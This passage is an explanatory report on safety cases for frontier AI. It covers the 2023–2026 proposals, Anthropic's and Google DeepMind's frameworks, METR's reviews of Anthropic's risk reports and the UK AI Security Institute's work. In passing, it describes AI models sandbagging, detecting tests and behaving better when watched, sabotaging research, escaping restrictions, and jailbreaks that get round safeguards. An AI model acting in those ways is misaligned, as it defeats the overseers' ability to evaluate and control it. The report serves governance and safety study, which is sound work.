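# Safety cases for frontier AI: the regulatory roles proposed in 2023 and 2024

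## What a safety case is and who proposed one for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. The operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write them, usually because regulators require one before they build or run anything. In 2023 and 2024, several groups of researchers, two advocacy organisations and a British government institute proposed safety cases, or something close to them, for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. They disagreed about the purpose of a safety case. Some expected it to guide the company that wrote it, some wanted a government to hold a copy, and some wanted it to determine whether a developer could release a model, or even train one.

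### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates each part with a sketch of a case for a hypothetical model.

The scope covers the system and the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, the model has one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer plans to offer it through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Anyone with a free account may use it, and a second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff. The scope also includes assumptions, which here allow for a year of improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software built around a model to make it more useful) and for a stated amount of further training. Once the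 model's gains exceed these allowances, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

The objectives define "safe enough". The sketch has one objective, a ceiling on the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. An objective has to concern outcomes, because a system can meet a design standard and be tested with the latest methods and still be dangerous.

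The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues use an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim into a series of red lines, each a dangerous capability, and argues that the model crosses none of them.

The evidence then has to support each of those smaller claims. The sketch lists a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of the expert consultation that set the red lines (with the experts' names), and test results with the script that produced them. It also lists a report from outside red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.

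If the experts overlooked a route to catastrophe, a case like this could reach the wrong conclusion even with accurate test results. A reviewer therefore has to check both that the evidence supports each smaller claim and that the claims together imply the objective. Because the system is presumed unsafe, a gap in the argument counts against the developer. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

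### How it differs from an evaluation and from a safety framework

A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, and its result is one piece of evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give the example of a set of questions about developing biological weapons, with a score above 50% as the warning sign. A low score establishes little by itself. The developer still has to argue that a model that fails the questions could not help a terrorist in practice. It also has to argue that the testers drew out the model's full ability, for instance by training it further on worked examples of the task, and that the result will hold for as long as the model is in use, even though users will keep finding better ways to prompt it. Proving that a model has a dangerous capability is much easier, because one demonstration is enough.

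A safety framework, also called a responsible scaling policy, is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier models. Sixteen companies committed in 2024 to publish one before an international AI summit the following year, and by October 2024 four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic. The companies set capability thresholds and list safeguards they might add once a model crosses one. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system in one setting. It can borrow the framework's structure, but Buhl and colleagues argue that the developer must do more than prove it followed the framework. It must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to release as planned.

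### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, the simplest of which is inability. They explain the four kinds by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the robber is an infant, or, in the case of AI, the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- Control: the robber is in jail, which corresponds to an AI system that might be capable of catastrophe but cannot bring one about because of monitoring, isolation or other restrictions.
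- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal, just as an AI system might be able to do great harm and yet reliably behave as its developer intends.
- Deference: the head of the security service vouches for the diamond, as a credible AI adviser might one day vouch for the safety of another AI system.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as their models became more powerful. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make a fair inability argument, the first of the four, but that nobody yet had a dependable way to support the other three. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, also held that no one could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Researchers therefore knew least about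 how to write safety cases for the models that would most need them, which was a problem for every role that people proposed for safety cases.

### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

A safety case normally passes through three stages. First, the developer writes it. Then a reviewer, which may be a separate team in the same company, an outside auditor or a regulator, looks for errors and omissions. Finally, a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a government agency, uses the case and the review to decide whether the developer may go ahead. One body can fill two of these roles, and regulators often both review and decide. In good practice, the developer starts to sketch the argument while still designing the system, and revises it after release when something changes, for instance when users discover a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

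These stages raise four questions whose answers distinguish the proposed roles: who writes the case, who reviews it, who decides, and what happens if the case fails. The last is easy to overlook. Depending on the role, the same inadequate document could lead to a difficult board meeting, a note in a government file, or a refusal to let the company release a model it has already paid to train.

In older industries such as nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations and railways, according to Buhl and colleagues, the law requires a company to write a safety case, which a regulator must approve before granting a licence to build or operate. In nuclear power, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts as well. In UK defence procurement, the state is the customer, and the Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. AISI took its own definition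 from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Aerospace companies and makers of autonomous vehicles also write safety cases for their own purposes, to inform decisions and to reassure the people who depend on their products.

Most of these arrangements replaced an earlier approach in which companies showed they had followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push a company to examine the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases moved that job to the company, which knows the system best.

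Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for it, partly because severe accidents are rare and hard to study, though they note that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Safety cases are harder to make for frontier AI than for a reactor, which has one purpose and a known site. Developers typically release a general-purpose model to a vast number of people, and no one can examine all the ways they might use it.

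### The main proposals, by date

- July 2023: Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a group of 24 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research organisation), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, called for safety standards that included risk assessments before deployment, and raised licences as one way to enforce them. The authors added that a name on the paper did not imply agreement with all of it, or endorsement by anyone's employer.
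- October 2023: Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, wanted companies to present affirmative evidence of safety before they developed AI systems above a certain amount of computing power. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group, and Andrea Miotti also for Conjecture, an AI company.
- October 2023, revised in May 2024: Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, urged governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and in the revised version, which appeared in the journal *Science*, they called for safety cases by name. The 24 original authors were mostly academics, among them Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.
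- March 2024: Clymer and colleagues, who came from Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, set out in detail how a developer could argue that its systems were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They wrote partly out of impatience with earlier proposals, including that of Anderljung and colleagues, which they found vague about what the evidence should look like.
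- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) introduced a model bill, a draft for Congress to adopt in whole or in part, which would create a federal agency to regulate frontier AI. According to the section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, the agency would judge an application to train a high-risk model partly on how well the developer had explained why the intended capabilities were safe.
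- Spring 2024: Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that regulators set limits for several kinds of risk and that developers show they stay below them. Two of the six authors were independent, and the others came from Columbia, Cambridge, the non-profit SaferAI and the University of California, Berkeley.
- August 2024: AISI announced that it would act as a hub for research on safety case sketches, working with two frontier AI companies and with outside groups that included the Centre for the Governance of AI.
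- October 2024: Buhl and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended that developers begin to write safety cases and share them with governments, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with safety rules.

Several of these documents are linked by shared authors or other ties, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than eight separate endorsements would be. Akash Wasil and Joshua Clymer each co-wrote two of the papers, and David Krueger of Cambridge co-wrote three. Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett worked on both the first proposal and the last. Thomas Larsen, one of Clymer's co-authors, belonged to the organisation that published the model bill a month later.

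The proposals also had different starting points. Miotti and Wasil, and later Wasil and colleagues, began with the burden of proof. They proposed affirmative safety, the principle that a developer must show its activity is safe before proceeding, so that missing evidence counts against it. Clymer and colleagues, AISI, and Buhl and colleagues focused more on the argument itself and what would make it convincing. The two concerns are compatible, but neither requires the other. A regulator can demand proof of safety without requiring a structured argument, and a company can write an excellent safety case that no one outside the company reads.

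## Guiding the developer's own decisions

In the most modest role proposed for safety cases, a developer writes the case for its own use, and its leaders read it before deciding whether to train or release a model. This role requires no regulator or new law.

### The internal procedure

Buhl and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the company writes and reviews the safety case and makes the decision itself. The case goes to senior management only after an internal review team has approved it. Different parts of the company should write the argument, review it and try to refute it. The Three Lines Model, common in corporate risk management, offers one way to divide the work. The staff who build a product manage its risks, a risk or compliance function oversees them, and internal audit checks both.

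Choosing reviewers involves a compromise between independence and experience. An ethics board is fairly independent of the people who built the model, but its members may have little time and little hands-on experience of frontier AI. The company's safety team has the experience, but it works alongside the people whose argument it must criticise. The choice matters because errors and confirmation bias have appeared in safety cases in other industries where review was weak. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new review body could start by giving advice and later gain the power to make decisions.

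An internal safety case has three proposed purposes. It can inform major decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. It can guide everyday risk management, since the development team can return to the argument throughout the model's life to see which safeguards are missing. It can also build trust among users, governments and the companies that build products on the model. These purposes can conflict, because management most needs to hear about the argument's weak points, while writers trying to reassure customers have a reason to play them down.

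A safety case combines evidence such as test scores and red-team reports into one assessment, rather than leaving leaders to draw their own conclusions from separate pieces. It also leaves the developer free to choose its methods, which is useful when the next model may need quite different safeguards. Because the writers have to spell out their reasoning, reviewers can spot gaps, and colleagues who disagree can find the exact claim they disagree about. If users later discover a way round a safeguard, staff can trace which claims depended on it. Executives who do not know the model well can learn whether it is safe and under what conditions.

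Buhl and colleagues describe two burdens that safety cases place on a company. It has to manage its risks to a fairly high standard before it can write a convincing case, and it has to keep records and organise them into an argument. They expect the risk management to add little burden for companies that already honour their public commitments, and they think templates and industry standards could reduce the paperwork. They don't mention delay, which could be a greater burden than either for a company racing its competitors to release.

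This procedure does not bind anyone by itself, since management can release the model despite an unfavourable review. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommend that developers commit not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review, which would in effect give the reviewers a veto. They add that developers could consider making this commitment for the very next generation, whose capabilities and risks are uncertain.

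Buhl and colleagues also advise that early safety cases will be experimental and that decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods improve. This is in slight tension with the recommendation, but the two are compatible if a failed case stops a release while a successful one is only one of several reasons to go ahead. A developer might also object that the rule could hold back a safe model whose safety is hard to put into writing. Buhl and colleagues concede that this could happen in theory, but find it hard to imagine in practice.

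### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both promised something similar in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), inspired by laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The first version, from September 2023, left ASL-4 largely undefined, but Anthropic expected that a model at that level would need an "affirmative case" for its safety, rather than just a failure to find anything dangerous.

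The October 2024 version made this promise more specific and set a condition for it. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress, the company would write an affirmative case about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The case would identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Since 2023 Anthropic had also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, so on paper it would have had to do so if it could not make the affirmative case.

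Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm unless the company added safeguards. It also listed progressively stronger measures for deployment, including a "safety case with red team validation". The company would use the safety case to set a target for how well its safeguards had to withstand attack. Red-teamers would then try to get round the safeguards, and the company would release the model only after the safeguards had met the target. If it had no adequate safeguards, it might pause the release or further development.

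Google DeepMind's promise was narrower, since it mainly concerned people misusing a released model, while Anthropic's concerned the model's own behaviour. But each company would use its own staff's capability evaluations to determine when the obligation began, and would itself decide whether the finished case was good enough.

### Five objections to voluntary policies

Miotti and Wasil published their criticism in October 2023, a month after Anthropic released its first policy and shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. They wanted governments to reject "responsible capabilities scaling", which was on the summit's agenda, as an answer to the risk of extinction.

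They objected mainly that the policies presumed safety until someone demonstrated danger. A company could keep building larger models until auditors had clear evidence that one already had a dangerous capability. In other high-risk industries, they argued, the company has to provide evidence of safety first. When the risk is extinction, waiting for the danger to appear may mean acting too late.

Anthropic's affirmative case only partly met this objection, because it reversed the burden of proof only for models that the company's tests had already placed at a high level. If the tests missed a capability, the model was still presumed safe. Miotti and Wasil also doubted the tests. To rule out danger, a company would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and dangerous capabilities, and an accurate test for each. No such lists existed, and people regularly discovered capabilities in a model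 long after millions had begun to use it.

They also complained that nobody oversaw the policies or could enforce them. Each company chose how to manage the risk and how much of it to accept. It could depart from its policy if it believed a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk, and it alone judged which competitor was irresponsible enough to justify this.

Another complaint was that the policies required no concrete commitments. A company did not have to specify in advance whether it would pause, or whom it would tell, if it found that its model could develop biological weapons. This was a fairer criticism of the general idea than of Anthropic, whose policy included a promise to pause.

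The remaining objection was that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know what would be needed to control an ASL-4 system, which meant it had promised to write an argument that nobody yet knew how to make. If the research was not finished in time, the company would have to either keep its promise and stop, or rewrite the promise. Buhl and colleagues accept that the safeguards did not exist, but argue that companies can use safety cases before the research is done, because a sufficiently dangerous model ought to wait until someone can write an adequate case for it.

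Other supporters of safety cases agreed with much of this criticism. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the *Science* version of their paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also wanted the law to place the burden of proof on developers. But until governments finished writing regulations, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures a company will take if it finds a particular dangerous capability in its models. These commitments had to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. Regulators could use the best ones as a starting point for standards that applied to everyone.

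Whether this answers Miotti and Wasil's concern depends on how voluntary policies will affect legislators. The policies could bring regulation closer by giving legislators something to copy, or delay it by persuading them that the companies are already managing the problem. Miotti and Wasil feared delay, and considered a summit that merely endorsed voluntary measures a failure.

Buhl and colleagues suggest addressing the lack of oversight by involving outside organisations. An outside organisation could supply part of the evidence, such as an audit of the company's governance. It could also check one point for the reviewers, for instance by rerunning a capability evaluation, or review the whole case for the board of directors. They also recommend that developers share their cases with governments and consider sharing them, redacted if necessary, with research organisations and the public.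 Such outside reviewers can embarrass a company but have no power to stop it, so the proposal doesn't resolve the complaint about enforcement.

### What the companies did next

Google DeepMind moved closer to the procedure that Buhl and colleagues had described. Under its February 2025 framework, the company would approve a model that had reached a critical capability level for general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An unreleased model can still do damage inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or escaping its restrictions.

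In October 2025, Anthropic tried out a written argument about misalignment for the models it had deployed by that summer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. They concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models. METR, then called ARC Evaluations, had earlier helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies that Miotti and Wasil attacked. The pilot thus had separate writers, internal reviewers and an outside reviewer, much as Buhl and colleagues had recommended, but it examined models already in use.

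In February 2026, Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the earlier versions, the company had promised to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks, with an exception, criticised by Miotti and Wasil, for dangerous competitors. It now publishes periodic reports that set out its arguments about the dangers of its models, and invites outsiders to review these reports.

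The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among Anthropic's failings in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker than the main policy because it had no binding provisions on using models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company can do more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier, and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strong safeguards against biological misuse.

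Flexibility is a reasonable justification, and Buhl and colleagues had also given it. They thought highly specific promises might not suit future models well, because nobody understood those models well and safeguards were changing fast. With a safety case, a company could promise an outcome, such as sufficient safeguards, and then argue that it had achieved it. But they paired this flexibility with a commitment not to deploy a model whose case had failed. Anthropic kept the written argument and made it longer and more public, but gave up the promise to stop.

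In 2023, Miotti and Wasil had warned that a company could excuse itself from a voluntary policy by pointing to its competitors. Anthropic did not need an excuse, because it could rewrite the policy. Companies did sometimes slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. They did so at their own discretion, not because a failed safety case obliged them to.

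### The August 2026 risk report

The second of the periodic reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 14 August and covered the period from February to July. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case more closely than anything the company had promised in 2024. The argument consists of eight claims, some of which rest on smaller ones:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
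2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
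6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent it even if a model were misaligned everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats thoroughly enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

Most of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished in 2024 appear here. The first claim is partly about inability, the next three are mainly about trustworthiness, and claims 5 and 6 are about control. Anthropic also included its own model Claude's review of the assessment, a small step towards deference, the kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues thought might come last. The company also listed ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models might detect tests more often than it believed, or their capabilities might change suddenly as the models grew.

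The report is less like a safety case in its timing. Anthropic publishes it periodically and covers several models at once, whereas Buhl and colleagues wanted a case for each model before management decided whether to release it. Anthropic describes a separate review that takes place before it uses a new model internally.

Publication has revealed information that a company might have preferred to keep private. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse, and marked down its earlier assessment as a result. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers several other admissions, including that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading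 during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good grade, and that it had once let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. These disclosures are a real improvement over 2023, when outsiders had little except a company's promises to judge it by.

### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points without altering its conclusions.

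The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

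Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely on the basis of an inability argument, although most of the company's eight claims concern trustworthiness and control. This may have made little difference to a decision about the July models, but it matters a great deal for later models, because an inability argument weakens with every gain in capability. If the other arguments are not yet strong enough to replace it, Anthropic has no adequate case ready for models capable of causing a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues had described this gap two years earlier.

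A veto would normally be a reason to doubt a favourable review, since an unfavourable one might never appear, but here Anthropic allowed a severe criticism to be published unchanged. The reviewers' limited access is a more serious weakness. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other material, answered written questions and allowed interviews with staff, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In October 2026 the reviewers could assess Anthropic's reasoning but had little means of checking the facts behind it.

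Earlier reviews had raised similar doubts. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might miss problems if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the first periodic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for revisions to the report that it expected Anthropic to publish. This is the best sign so far that outside review can improve a company's argument even when the reviewer has no power over the decision.

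A November review shows what fuller access can add. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Crossing such a threshold would have triggered the affirmative case under the 2024 policy. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

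Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, doubts that checking a company's safety case is the best use of outside reviewers at this stage. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risk, gather evidence on them and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

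Anthropic's terms for the November work allowed only part of this. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, reports that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster.

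## Confidential sharing with the UK AI Safety Institute

Anthropic chose to show METR its confidential evidence, and set the terms. A government institute could also act as the outside reader, and in 2024 AISI was the obvious candidate in Britain. In August of that year, AISI offered a research programme on what safety cases might look like, but it did not ask developers to submit any and described no procedure for doing so. In October, Buhl and colleagues recommended that developers share the safety cases for their actual models with governments, and gave AI safety institutes as an example.

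### The arrangement that Buhl and colleagues proposed

Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers write safety cases for their next generation of models and share them with outsiders, especially governments. Governments would obtain voluntary commitments from the companies, sign memorandums of understanding with them (written statements of what each side intends, usually without legal force) and build a secure platform for receiving the safety cases. In the longer term, governments could consider giving feedback on the cases and could issue guidance on good practice after talks with industry and independent experts. They could also lower the companies' costs by funding or carrying out research, for instance on templates.

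The company would still write the safety case and decide whether to release the model, but officials would see the company's reasoning as well as its test scores. Developers learn about their models before anyone else does, but Buhl and colleagues caution that some of this knowledge is tacit and may be hard to convey even when the law requires developers to share information.

### What AISI offered in August 2024

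AISI presented its programme as a complement to its own tests of frontier models. It thought capability evaluations were enough to rule out the most severe risks from the models available at the time, such as an irreversible loss of human control. More capable models might need other arguments, and AISI focused the programme on those. It planned to produce "safety case sketches", which set out the arguments and evidence that researchers expect to need for a particular safety method, with guesses where the details do not exist yet.

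AISI planned three activities:

- It would do its own research on how to structure safety cases, and write sketches for a variety of methods.
- It would support and circulate other people's research, through collaborations, advice and discussion forums for AI companies, civil society organisations and research groups.
- It would informally evaluate and red-team the sketches, to find their limitations and the questions that needed more work.

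Red-teaming a sketch resembles reviewing a real safety case, but a flaw in a sketch leads to more research, whereas a flaw in a real case might be a reason to delay a release. One of AISI's examples was a sketch for AI control, in which a red team tries to break the system that contains a model. The writers would have to specify where the model was running, which controls surrounded it and what the red team could do, including whether it could keep trying new jailbreaks. AISI wanted this much detail because readers can find holes more easily in a specific argument, although it applies to fewer systems.

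AISI had already begun work with two frontier AI companies, which it did not name. In the same post, it praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for including safety cases in their frameworks, but it did not identify them as the two partners. AISI was also working with Apollo Research on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, with Redwood Research on control and the threats it has to withstand, and with the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence. Another unnamed organisation was working on automated AI safety.

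AISI's default was to publish the sketches so that companies, academics and civil society could inspect them and build on them. For more sensitive collaborations, it would have people with different kinds of expertise examine the work, and would then extract the parts and lessons suitable for a wider audience. This is the closest the post comes to describing a confidential channel, but it concerns joint research. The post leaves open who would see a company's real safety case, how AISI would store it, and what AISI would do if the case were poor.

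AISI believed that no one could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, but it considered an early start crucial. Sketches of such cases would show which research was most urgent while there was still time to do it, and many of the lessons would carry over even if the safety methods changed. Sketches would also expose disagreements among researchers, who differed widely on questions such as whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. AISI also considered the objection that the work would be unnecessary if progress levelled off before models became dangerous. It answered that nobody could be sure whether this would happen, so someone should prepare for both possibilities.

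### Why confidential, and why voluntary

A safety case specifies the model's architecture, training process and safeguards, all of which would interest a competitor. Buhl and colleagues expected cases to contain "proprietary and sensitive information" and therefore wanted any government reviewer to be able to receive and store them securely. They did not list the sensitive parts, but these probably include details that could help someone misuse the model. A red-team report may record which attacks succeeded, and a candid account of a monitoring system has to include what it misses. A company that had to publish its whole safety case would have a reason to leave out such details, even though reviewers need them most.

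Sharing had to be voluntary because AISI had no statutory powers and so could not demand documents. A voluntary arrangement could also begin at once, without new legislation. Companies might be more open with AISI because it could not punish them, at least if they did not expect it to become their regulator. Buhl and colleagues discussed compulsory submission separately, as a form of regulation.

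### A reader without power

The weakness is that a company could release a model even if AISI found its safety case inadequate. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in a speech in October 2026 that the government would legislate wherever necessary. But he gave companies that could not adequately control the risks only non-binding advice: "do not release the system".

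A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the same problem. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praised AISI's work but observed that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company's safety assessment differed from the public one. An unfavourable review of a safety case would matter most in this last situation.

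Dependence on companies' goodwill also affects which safety cases AISI would see. A company with a weak case has the most reason to withhold it, or to send it too late for comments to make a difference. AISI also has a reason to be gentle in its comments if it needs companies to keep sharing their cases. Both problems can arise from ordinary incentives, without bad faith on either side.

Confidentiality also prevents the public from judging the review. Buhl and colleagues recognise this as a disadvantage of safety cases compared with fixed rules, which are usually public and short enough for outsiders to check. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. AISI could publish guidance and submit to audits, but it would have no decisions to explain. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports are a better model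 because they gave METR's conclusions without revealing the confidential evidence. AISI could do the same only if its agreements with companies gave it the right to publish its conclusions.

The best reply to these objections is that reviewers should gain experience before they are given powers. Buhl and colleagues expect reviews of frontier AI to depend even more on judgement than reviews in other industries. Governments would have to attract specialists from the private sector, perhaps with unusually high salaries, and those specialists would then need safety cases to practise on. This is a reason to begin with a body that only gives advice. An inexperienced regulator with powers from Parliament might accept bad arguments or reject good ones.

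Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, drew a parallel with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. AISI has over a hundred technical experts. The parallel supports the view that a state needs expertise as well as laws, but the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, and AISI does not. The argument for voluntary sharing also depends on companies sending AISI their safety cases. Without those cases, the institute can gain experience in testing models and writing safety case sketches, but not in judging a developer's argument for a model it badly wants to release.

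### The template and the later papers

In late 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI produced a template for part of a safety case, an argument that a model lacks the ability to increase the risk of cyberattacks. As the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains, a developer would build the argument in stages:

1. It divides the total cyber risk into "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
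2. It concentrates on the easiest of these. If the model cannot manage the easiest harmful actions, it very probably cannot manage the harder ones.
3. It chooses tasks to stand in for the real attacks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Expert opinion or baseline experiments have to justify the choice.
4. It tests the model on these tasks, or measures how much the model helps people to do them, and explains why the tests are good enough. That includes evidence that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and that the testers drew out its full ability.

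AISI pointed out that developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite a capability evaluation to show that a model is safe. Writing the argument down also shows where it might fail as models improve. If a model scores close to the danger threshold, for instance, the argument depends much more on whether the practice tasks resemble real attacks and whether the threshold is in the right place. The template did not set thresholds, and AISI noted that governments were still working on them after agreeing to do so in Seoul. It also left out the rest of a full case, such as whether the company had a sound safety culture and properly trained staff.

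AISI called the template a proof of concept and asked any developer applying it to a real system to get in touch. This was closer to requesting a real safety case than anything in the August post, but AISI was offering to work together, not setting out a procedure for submitting cases.

In February 2025, AISI published a longer defence of the idea, *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which argued that safety cases could help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep their commitments about safety frameworks. Its four authors included Marie Buhl, the lead author of the October 2024 paper. She also co-wrote the accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which judged that safety cases were probably most useful for decisions inside companies for the time being. The authors could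 "imagine" companies sharing cases with third parties in future, and publishing them in some form. Their examples included a developer sending its case to an outside red team and an incident team consulting the case after a jailbreak appears on social media. None involved a developer submitting a case to AISI.

The institute's later research also stayed focused on how to construct the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, later work at AISI built directly on the framework of Clymer and colleagues, which has four kinds of argument.

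By December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have given AISI a complete safety case. This is weak evidence that none had, because a confidential arrangement might leave no public trace. Companies did cooperate with the institute in other ways. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. But AISI can run such tests without the developer explaining in writing why it thinks its model is safe enough.

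### Has Britain given AISI legal powers?

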